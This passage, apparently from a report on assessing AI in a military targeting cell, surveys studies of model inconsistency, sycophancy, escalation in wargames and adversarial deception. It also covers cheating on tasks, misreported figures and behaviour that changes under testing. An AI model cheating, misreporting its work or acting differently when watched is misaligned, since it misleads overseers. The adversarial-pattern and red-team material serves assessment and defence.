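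In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice in a simulated crisis, let them answer in their own words, and scored how much each model's answers to the same question differed in meaning. All five gave answers that differed in substance, and some of the recommended courses of action had little or nothing in common. For most models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the random choice of tokens did.

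The models in that study are now two years old. Variety in advice can also be useful, and two good staff officers may propose different plans. Inconsistency is more clearly a fault when a question has one right answer, and there is evidence on how current models handle such questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an unusual instruction exactly. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

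The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, which required a model to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure. The strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Claude Opus 5.5, which was right 91% of the time on single tries, scored only 63%.

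A model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. All sixteen answers are therefore right much more often than the 61% (0.97¹⁶) expected if each had an independent 97% chance of being right. The same model usually answers a close variant of the question correctly, so repeating a question is a weak check and an assessor can do better by rewording it.

A second model from another supplier provides only a limited check on the first. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same variant of a question. In one group of four variants about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three caused few errors. If a headquarters used one model to check another's summaries, some errors would get past both, which is another case of the common-cause problem.

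These percentages are not error rates for staff work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The best models also did better than individual human volunteers, who answered 91% of the original questions correctly. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, while models did worst on pictures, so people may catch more errors by checking what a model reports from an image than by checking its sums.

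Many of the errors were also hard to spot, because in about 40% of the failed cases the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A summary that reports four vehicles instead of five, or puts the right street in the wrong district, looks as reliable as a correct one.

For the cell, the assessor could take 100 past recommendations and prepare four versions of each. One version might list the reports in a different order, and another might rename the town. The model processes each version four times, and the assessor compares the advice (pass, reject or hold), ignoring differences in phrasing. If the advice on a building changes from "hold" to "pass" when only the order of the reports has changed, the evidence is probably ambiguous, and the reviewer should know that.

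### Ten steps in a row

Reliability matters more when an agent carries out a chain of steps. To prepare one recommendation, an agent might search for reports, extract an address, match it to a map, look up the building in a database and take six more steps. If each step is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten will be right about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), so more than a quarter of the recommendations would contain an error.

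For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. If checks between the steps catch and correct half the errors at every step, each step is effectively right 98.5% of the time and the chain succeeds about 86% of the time.

Real steps are seldom independent. If each of ten steps is correct 97% of the time, the whole chain would succeed 97% of the time if the errors always occurred together, for instance because every step used the same wrong address, and 70% of the time if they never did. An agent may also correct an earlier mistake, which would raise the success rate, or build on it, which would not. The assessor therefore has to test complete chains as well as single steps, and record where each faulty chain first went wrong. An agent that picks the wrong town in the second step can do the remaining eight correctly and still produce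 a convincing file on the wrong building.

### Agreement with the user

Late in training, developers often have people compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to support whatever the question seems to assume, which researchers call sycophancy. Kelly and colleagues saw a related fault in 8% of the wrong answers, where a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail.

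Officers in a headquarters often reveal what they expect by how they phrase a question. An officer could send the same ten reports with "Confirm that this is a barracks" or "Could this be a school?" To test for sycophancy, the assessor keeps the reports fixed and changes only the question, using one neutral version and one that leans each way. If the model describes 20 of 200 buildings as military after the neutral question and 32 after "Confirm that this is a barracks", the wording alone has added 12 buildings.

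In a second test, the user objects to the model's answer without offering new evidence, for example by writing that the commander sees it differently. The assessor counts how often the model abandons right answers and how often it abandons wrong ones. A model that abandons both equally often is responding to the pressure rather than re-examining the reports. The test should also include objections with new evidence, because a model that never changed its answer would pass the first part but be useless to a reviewer who had just received a better image.

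The crew of the Vincennes passed a false expectation from one person to another until the captain acted on it. A sycophantic model would have repeated that expectation confidently, and its answer could have seemed like a second opinion. Experiments with operators are needed to find out how much weight officers would give such an answer.

### Meeting the wording and missing the purpose

Training rewards a model for achieving a high score, which is only a proxy for what the developers want. If a shortcut earns the score without doing the work, training can reinforce the shortcut. In the cell, an agent told to clear the backlog by 18:00 could mark doubtful sites as resolved, which would clear the backlog but defeat the purpose of the review.

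Cheating by advanced AI models was common in the middle of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks and looked for cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that by December the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Neither result concerns military planning, where success is harder to score and a shortcut may be harder to recognise.

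One useful test is to give the model a task with no valid solution. The assessor might choose a site that no available weapon can strike while keeping estimated civilian deaths below a set limit, then ask for three ways to strike it within that limit. The correct answer is that no option meets the limit. A model that follows the request too literally may instead produce three options by assuming that fewer people live nearby.

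The assessor should check a plan's assumptions directly rather than rely on the model's description of them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick trial of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in which the model sometimes described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its own code. The author calls the findings very tentative, but comparing a plan's stated figures with those used in the calculation takes little effort.

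### Recommending escalation

Several groups of researchers have tested whether language models favour escalation, or raising the intensity of a conflict. There is no settled explanation of why they might. Possible reasons include the large Cold War literature in their training text that treats small nuclear weapons as usable, and the absence of the fear that may have restrained leaders during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Historians also write more about wars than about crises that faded away, so the training text may contain few examples of backing down.

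The early studies used models that few people would choose today. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models play eight fictional nations that could negotiate, arm or attack. The five models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave national security experts and models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by small changes in the scenario.

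#### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to the law of targeting. One model at a time played all six nations in a 14-turn air conflict. On each turn, every nation could take three actions from a list of 30, ranging from messages to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets: a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a residential city and a commercial airport. Another five were strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations.

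Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split equally across three regions. Depending on the model, between 17% and 67% of the simulations included at least one strike on a civilian target. The average number of such strikes per simulation was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. These averages are imprecise because each comes from just 30 simulations, and only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically reliable. The region made no detectable difference.

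Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns could take 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes were under 2% of the possible total, but the law does not excuse attacks on hospitals because they are rare, and a planning officer who proposed one every few weeks would be removed. The models also chose strikes with higher estimated casualties as the crisis went on. Drinkall estimated the casualties of each civilian and mixed-use strike from past attacks, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The estimates rest on three historical cases for each type of target, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

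The design also made unlawful choices easy by listing them as options. A model that picks "strike civilian hospital" from a menu might never suggest it unprompted. For the cell, an assessor would do better to ask the model for courses of action in free text and have a military lawyer read them.

#### Nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested more recent models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

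| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages show how often each model reached at least that level in the games it played. In the last column, both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, which raised a lesser choice to the maximum. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately, in one game. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The only game without them was one in which GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns.

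No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest choice in the tournament was to return to the starting position, which models selected 6.9% of the time. Threats seldom led the opponent to de-escalate. After one player took a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced the violence only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An assessor who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have called it restrained. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. With only 21 games, the exact percentages are imprecise, but a shift from 17% to 100% is unlikely to be chance.

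#### Do current models behave alike?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon. Neither Drinkall nor Payne tested a model from xAI or Nvidia, whose products the Pentagon now uses alongside those of OpenAI and Google. There is therefore little direct public evidence about the models that a headquarters would use today.

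Some tendencies may persist from one generation of models to the next. Payne sees parallels with an earlier tournament in a simpler game, where older models from the same companies showed similar styles of play. Other behaviour can change within months. On the strict measure used by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%. The studies of 2024 to early 2026 give an assessor good reasons to test for escalation, but a result for one version does not carry over to its replacement.

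### How far the games apply to staff work

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. In the games, the models played heads of state with victory conditions, and some prompts warned that the opportunity might not come again, whereas a model in a headquarters drafts text for an officer, who can ignore it. A person given the same role and warning might also try to win.

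This objection limits what the percentages can show, but a tendency seen in a game could still affect the plans a model drafts. An officer who asks for three courses of action chooses among those three. If a model that never conceded anything in 21 games also leaves waiting and withdrawal out of its plans, the commander will have only attacks to choose from. The assessor can easily check this by requesting plans for 50 past situations in which the staff decided to wait, and counting how often the model offers waiting or getting a new image as an option.

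Another objection is that the prompt largely determines the result. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) supports this, reporting that two simple changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's design without retraining a model. Calls to keep language models out of such work are therefore premature. A headquarters can and should write better instructions than a researcher who is looking for failures.

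A few sentences can make a model more cautious, but others can make it more aggressive, even if their writer doesn't intend that. Messages in a targeting cell often mention deadlines, such as "The vehicles will leave within the hour." In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was cautious without a deadline and aggressive with one. The assessor should therefore test the model with the headquarters' actual instructions, then add deadlines, bad news and an impatient commander to see whether the instructions still work.

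Human players escalate too, and neither Drinkall nor Payne had people play the same games for comparison. Payne points out that the record of human restraint with nuclear weapons covers only 80 years and includes no case in which great powers used them in a crisis, so human restraint might also fail under enough pressure. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people and found the models more aggressive, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

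The comparison is worth repeating locally. Five officers and the model can work on the same 30 cases, and graders can rate how forceful each answer is without knowing which came from the model. Equal average ratings would not fully show that the model and the officers carry the same risk. A rash officer may work alongside a cautious one, but a model used in every headquarters would bias all of them in the same direction at once.

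### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in use as it does under test, but recent models often recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

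A model can mention that it may be in a test without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases where it did act, and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse.

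Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. peralice placed Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment that tempts models to take forbidden shortcuts, and the model took them in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single environment, picked because it seemed likely to show a difference, so they demonstrate that the effect can occur but give little indication of how common it is.

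*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. Some models seem to infer the examiner's aims incorrectly and act on that inference.

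A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested mainly weakens the evidence from good results. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable for a task. A suitable model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and an unsuitable one would pass 20% of the time if it behaved as it does in use. A pass then raises the chance that the model is suitable from 50% to 83%. If an unsuitable model that recognises the test passes 80% of the time, a pass raises the chance to only 54%. A failure still lowers it to 20%.

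A supplier may dismiss a test failure by arguing that the model had recognised the simulation. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same advice applies to the crisis games, although Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a test can also overstate the failure rate in use.

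Whether a model recognises that it is being tested probably matters least in tests of ability. A model that cannot keep track of ten dates will lose some of them either way, although it may make fewer mistakes if it works on the problem for longer. Recognition can distort tests of restraint, honesty and shortcut-taking more, because a model may be able to behave well but not do so in ordinary use.

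The assessor can build test cases from the cell's own files, with the usual message formats, abbreviations and typing errors, so that they resemble ordinary work as closely as possible. It also helps to mark a random sample of the model's everyday output by the same rules. If the model drops critical dates from 2% of its summaries in the test and from 6% of those in the sample, the cell should plan for 6%.

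## Testing against deception that needs no break-in

Test cases built from a cell's own files show how its software handles ordinary work, but an enemy can also rearrange the scene before any sensor records it. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises the theory of the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who divide deception into hiding the true and showing the false. Most schemes combine the two. An army that covers its launchers with nets may also put dummies in the next field, because a searcher who mistakes the dummies for launchers may stop looking.

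### What an adversary can change

Camouflage works against a recognition model because the model detects targets by their resemblance to its training images. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, imagine an enemy who learns that a model was trained only on tanks in desert colours and repaints its own tanks in woodland colours. Staff add to the error if they assume that an image contains no target because the model has not drawn a box on it.

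Decoys exploit the assumption that whatever looks like a launcher is one. Suppose an area contains 20 real launchers, and the enemy adds 80 dummies that the model cannot distinguish from them. Even if the model makes no other errors, only 20% of its launcher flags are correct. The cell still spends time on the dummies that reviewers reject.

False signals include radio traffic from a headquarters that does not exist and fake navigation signals that make a drone miscalculate its position. Software that combines intelligence usually raises its confidence when two sources agree, which is reasonable only if the sources are independent. Suppose 1% of sites hold a launcher, and an image and a radio signal each multiply the odds that a site holds one by ten. If the two are independent, together they raise the probability to about 50%. If the enemy puts a transmitter beside every dummy launcher,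 the signal adds no information, and the probability stays at about 9%, the same as with the image alone.

An adversary can also stage activity, such as moving lorries towards a river crossing it has no plan to use. This works because staff assume that preparations reveal intentions, and it works best when they already expect an attack there. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead the Germans about where to concentrate their defences.

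An adversary who plants public information relies on software or analysts treating each post as a separate witness. AI-generated pictures make such posts easy to produce. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) argues that these pictures could surprise an opponent who has no rules for responding to them. Its hypothetical case involves a cyber attack that inserts false satellite images into a commercial supply, but an adversary could also post false photographs openly and wait for the cell's software to collect them.

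Deception can begin before a developer trains the model. Starck and colleagues describe an enemy who paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, knowing that foreign sensors will photograph them. A model trained on those photographs may learn to rely on the star. In wartime, the enemy removes the stars from its tanks and can paint them on civilian vehicles. An audit of the training labels would find no errors, because every vehicle labelled as a tank was a tank.

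### Patterns that fool only a model

A good inflatable tank fools both an analyst and a model because both rely largely on its shape. Other deceptions mislead a model but not a person. In a demonstration that Starck and colleagues cite, researchers changed the colours in a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a model then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

Tiny changes can have this effect because a model adds up contributions from many pixels. A simplified model multiplies each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by that pixel's weight, then adds the results to get the score for "lorry". Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the weights average 0.05 in size, and someone shifts each pixel's brightness by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. In the earlier example, "missile launcher" beat "lorry" by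 only 3, so the label would change although the picture looked the same.

Adjusting every pixel normally requires access to the image feed, which makes it a cyber attack. Without that access, the adversary has to put a pattern on the object, and the pattern has to work in dust, in changing light, and from angles the adversary does not choose.

A pattern that works can affect many headquarters at once, because every copy of a model has the same weights. Suppose a decoy fools any one analyst 30% of the time, and ten headquarters each have an analyst who judges it independently. The chance that it fools all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten headquarters instead use the same model and receive similar images, a pattern that fools one copy will probably fool the rest on the same day. Using different models offers some protection, though an attack developed on one can work on another.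 When headquarters share a model, a correction can also reach them all at once, provided that somebody notices the problem.

Starck and colleagues recommend keeping a human in the loop. This is good protection against a pattern that makes a lorry look like a launcher, because the reviewer opens the flagged image and sees a lorry. It does little against a pattern that makes a launcher look like a lorry, because nobody reviews images the software has not flagged. The cell would also need people to examine a random sample of unflagged images.

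### Whether AI favours the hider or the finder

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence that ordinary camouflage still works against automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He considered the technology effective in large offensives, where targets are exposed. This is one manufacturer's estimate, without a count of targets, and it concerns drones rather than headquarters software. But Matviyuk has little reason to understate the abilities of drones he sells, and his estimate comes from use against an enemy who is trying to hide.

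The same war also supports the opposite view. RAND's summary of the war's lessons lists persistent surveillance and greater battlefield transparency among the reasons attacking has become harder. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) finds that new technologies, including 3D printing and commercial sensing, create both opportunities and difficulties for deceivers. 3D printing can make decoys cheaper, but commercial satellites give the other side another chance to check them.

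#### The Atlantic Council's study

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) asked how adversaries might counter the alliance's military AI. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The study began with published documents and expert interviews, tested the resulting assumptions at a closed workshop in Washington, and then developed future scenarios.

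Interviewees and workshop participants named four actions as the most likely: blinding reconnaissance sensors, spreading misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms recognize, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. The first two need no break-in. Kunertova adds that models are mostly trained on synthetic data or data from earlier conflicts, so an adversary can exploit whatever is new about the current conflict.

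The experts judged humans to be the most vulnerable element, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. This does not quite mean that staff are easier to deceive than models, because the human weaknesses include cognitive bias, the loss of skills, and phishing and social engineering, which intruders often use to gain access. The rankings are also based on expert opinion rather than a count of attacks. Kunertova's warning that foreign interference can be hard to distinguish from a system failure is easier to apply, because an assessor can test whether a cell's staff can tell the two apart.

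#### RAND's case for the hider

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines hiding versus finding, quantity versus quality, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus defence. It recommends, among other things, that American forces use AI in ways that exploit deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. The aim is to leave the searching side with too many plausible targets, even if all the real ones are visible.

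The report argues that even an extremely capable AI cannot analyse information it does not have. It also argues that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. War on the Rocks published a similar argument about sensor fusion in 2019, adding that faith in perfect battlefield knowledge owed much to wishful thinking.

The point about missing information is convincing, but the mathematical one is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst cases, and a headquarters usually needs only a good approximation. A deceiver would have to create hard cases deliberately and keep creating them as the finder's software improved.

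#### What combined sensors can do

Using several sensors can help the finder because a decoy that fools a camera may not fool a thermal sensor or radar. Suppose a decoy has an independent 50% chance of fooling each of three sensors. If the cell accepts a target only when all three agree, it accepts 12.5% of decoys. However, it would also accept a camouflaged launcher that each sensor detects half the time only 12.5% of the time. If the cell accepts a detection from any one sensor, it finds 87.5% of the launchers but also accepts 87.5% of the decoys.

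Adding sensors therefore helps only if they respond differently to real and false targets, and counting how many agree does not ensure that they do. A sensor that detects a hot engine might tell a real target from a decoy, until the enemy puts a heater in the decoy. The finder's main advantage is that each feature the enemy has to add makes deception more expensive. The deceiver's main advantage is that a mobile launcher may need to stay hidden for only an hour.

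The two sides of this debate agree more than they seem to. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, expects AI to make hiding harder and camouflage and decoys more important as a result. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* describes AI as excellent at finding objects in clutter but easy to fool. Deception probably works best with small mobile targets and cheap decoys, and worst with large installations that satellites have photographed for years. Neither general claim gives a headquarters an error rate, so it needs to test its own sensors against its likely enemy's methods.

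### DARPA's SABER programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme called SABER to develop such tests. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have known since 2014 how to manipulate AI through its inputs, but have mostly shown this in simulations or tightly controlled settings, so the risks to systems in the field "remain largely unknown". *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager, adds that the Pentagon has no suitable test ground, techniques or accreditation rules for this work.

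SABER is building a red team, a group of testers who play the adversary. The team can combine physical methods such as decoys and printed patches with electronic warfare, cyber operations and attacks designed for AI models. The programme includes cyber methods only if they affect the AI, so its scope is broader than non-cyber deception but narrower than general network security. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the surroundings, sensors and data links.

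The plan lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle as it crosses difficult terrain. In the other, the team tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four rounds of experiments, so the testers can learn from one round before the next.

Most public information about progress comes from contract announcements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA does not seem to have published any exercise results by early December 2026.

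Those results will apply only partly to a targeting cell. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme excludes language models and does not develop defences, though the red team will share what it learns with the systems' owners. Patches and decoys that mislead a drone's camera may well mislead the cell's image recogniser. SABER will not show whether planted posts can distort a summary, or whether a distorted summary would mislead a reviewer.

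### Giving a red team its task

A red team for the cell needs a specific goal that anyone can check afterwards, such as getting a decoy onto the approved strike list, keeping a real launcher off it for six hours, or making a mock school on a test range pass as a barracks. The assessor should set the goal beforehand, because a team that chooses it afterwards can present almost any odd result as a success. The exercise also needs its own copy of the database and must not be connected to live weapons, so that a false report cannot end up in a real strike plan.

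The red team's knowledge of the model matters as much as its skill. DARPA plans to run tests at four levels of access. In white-box tests, the red team knows in detail how the model works, and in grey-box tests it knows some of those details. In black-box tests it can usually only submit inputs and observe outputs, and "hidden-box" presumably means that it cannot do even that. White-box tests are the quickest way to find out whether a weakness exists, while tests with less access give a better idea of what an enemy could do today.

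Comparing the levels also shows how much protection depends on secrecy. If a deception succeeds 60% of the time with full knowledge of the model and 5% without it, secrecy is providing most of the protection, which could disappear if the enemy captured a drone that carried the model. Starck and colleagues also describe a slower way to learn about a model, in which the enemy sends out different vehicles and watches which ones provoke a response.

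The budget should cover money, working days, people and computing. DARPA sets no limit on computing in advance but counts it when judging the red team. For the cell, the assessor could give one team a few thousand dollars and a week, and another ten times as much. If both succeed equally often, even a poorly equipped enemy is a threat. The teams must also deal with every sensor the cell uses, since a decoy that fools only the camera has not fooled the whole system.

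Reviewers can be told that an exercise is under way, but not which cases are false. The exercise has to include real targets among the decoys, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### Scoring the results

Suppose the red team sets out 40 decoy launchers, and the assessor includes 40 real ones for comparison. The cell might produce these results:

| Stage | Decoys remaining | Real launchers remaining |
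|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 40 |
| After the model has flagged them | 30 | 36 |
| After a check by a second sensor | 18 | 32 |
| After a reviewer's decision | 12 | 24 |

The deception succeeded in 12 of 40 cases, or 30%, and with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%. The second sensor rejected 40% of the decoys that reached it but only 11% of the real launchers. The reviewers stopped a third of the remaining decoys, but also a quarter of the remaining launchers, so most of their apparent skill at noticing deception may be general caution. The assessor should ask them to record the reason for each rejection, since "the vehicle casts no shadow" suggests they spotted a decoy, while "the image is blurred" could apply equally to a real launcher.

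If each decoy cost $10,000, the enemy would have paid $400,000 for 12 successes, or about $33,000 each. The assessor can compare that figure with the cost of the missiles the cell would have wasted on the successful decoys. The assessor also has to count the decoys that failed, because 30 of the 40 took up a person's or a sensor's time.

Small trials can make a slight difference look meaningful. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes an experiment in which the opposing side attempted nine feints. Prediction software identified four and the human staff three, a difference the paper calls statistically insignificant. The experiment contained no hidden forces, so it could not test whether the software or the staff would have found them. A fair score would also count false alarms alongside the feints correctly identified.

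SABER combines its measures into one number for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle that slows from 20 to 5 kilometres an hour under attack has a P of 0.25. T is the time needed to create the attack and C is the attack's cost, both on a standard scale. The weights a, b and c add up to one. The programme requires R to be 20% above its starting value by the third round of each exercise and aims for 40% by the fourth.

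A single score makes improvement easy to track, but it can rank a useless attack above a damaging one. With equal weights, an attack that has no effect (P = 1) but is quick and cheap (T and C both 0.1) gets an R of 2.5. An attack that removes 80% of the system's performance (P = 0.2) but takes longer and costs more (T = 0.5, C = 0.8) gets only 2. An assessor should report success, time and cost separately, and set a minimum effect an attack must have before its low cost counts in its favour.

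## Measuring whether operators rely on the system correctly

To find out whether operators rely on a system correctly, an assessor has to know what they do when it is right as well as when it is wrong. The decoy trial covered both cases by counting the real launchers that reviewers rejected as well as the decoys, and assessors need to cover both in ordinary work too.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

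Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer in the imagined cell who approves a school because the software calls it a barracks makes an error of commission. A reviewer who overlooks a clinic because the software has not marked it makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Calibrated reliance varies with the system's accuracy. If the software is accurate in clear weather and poor in snow, a reviewer who accepts 80% of its flags in both is badly calibrated, even if 80% matches its average accuracy.

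These labels are easy to misapply to a single event. Crootof names automation bias as a cause of the Vincennes shootdown, while *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion. Neither label fits the findings of the Navy's investigation well. Measuring reliance requires many cases with known answers. For each case, the assessor shows operators the system's advice and records whether the advice was right and whether they followed it.

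Suppose that 50 of the cell's 1,000 daily recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers accept 20% of the wrong ones and reject 40% of the right ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 950 right recommendations | 570 (correct use) | 380 (algorithm aversion) |
| 50 wrong recommendations | 10 (automation bias) | 40 (correct rejection) |

The reviewers reduce the list's error rate from 5% to 1.7%, since only 10 of the 580 recommendations they pass are wrong. But they also reject 380 sound recommendations, and fewer than one in ten of their rejections is justified. A commander who looked only at the ten errors would conclude that the reviewers trusted the software too much, and one who looked only at the rejections would conclude that they trusted it too little.

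Training reviewers to avoid one kind of mistake can make them commit the other more often. After a course on the failures of AI, they might accept only 10% of the wrong recommendations but reject 60% of the right ones. They would then let five errors through and lose 570 sound recommendations. They would have become more cautious without becoming much better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Giving them a newer image of each building might instead lead them to accept 10% of the wrong recommendations and reject 20% of the right ones. They would still let five errors through but would lose only 190 sound recommendations. An assessor who counted only the errors let through would see the same result for the course and the images.

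The cases also need a factual question with a known answer, such as "Is this a barracks?", rather than a question about whether to strike. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law of war permits forces to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one. A reviewer may agree that a building is a barracks and still reject the strike because families live next door, and scoring that decision as algorithm aversion would penalise good judgement.

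A survey of operators' trust in the system cannot provide the data for this table, because it does not record whether a given piece of advice was right or what the operator did with it.

### The nine-country experiment

The largest test of this kind in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), used 9,000 adult members of the public from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had five practice rounds with no time limit, and learned after each whether they had been right.

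Participants then completed ten rounds, each giving them seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

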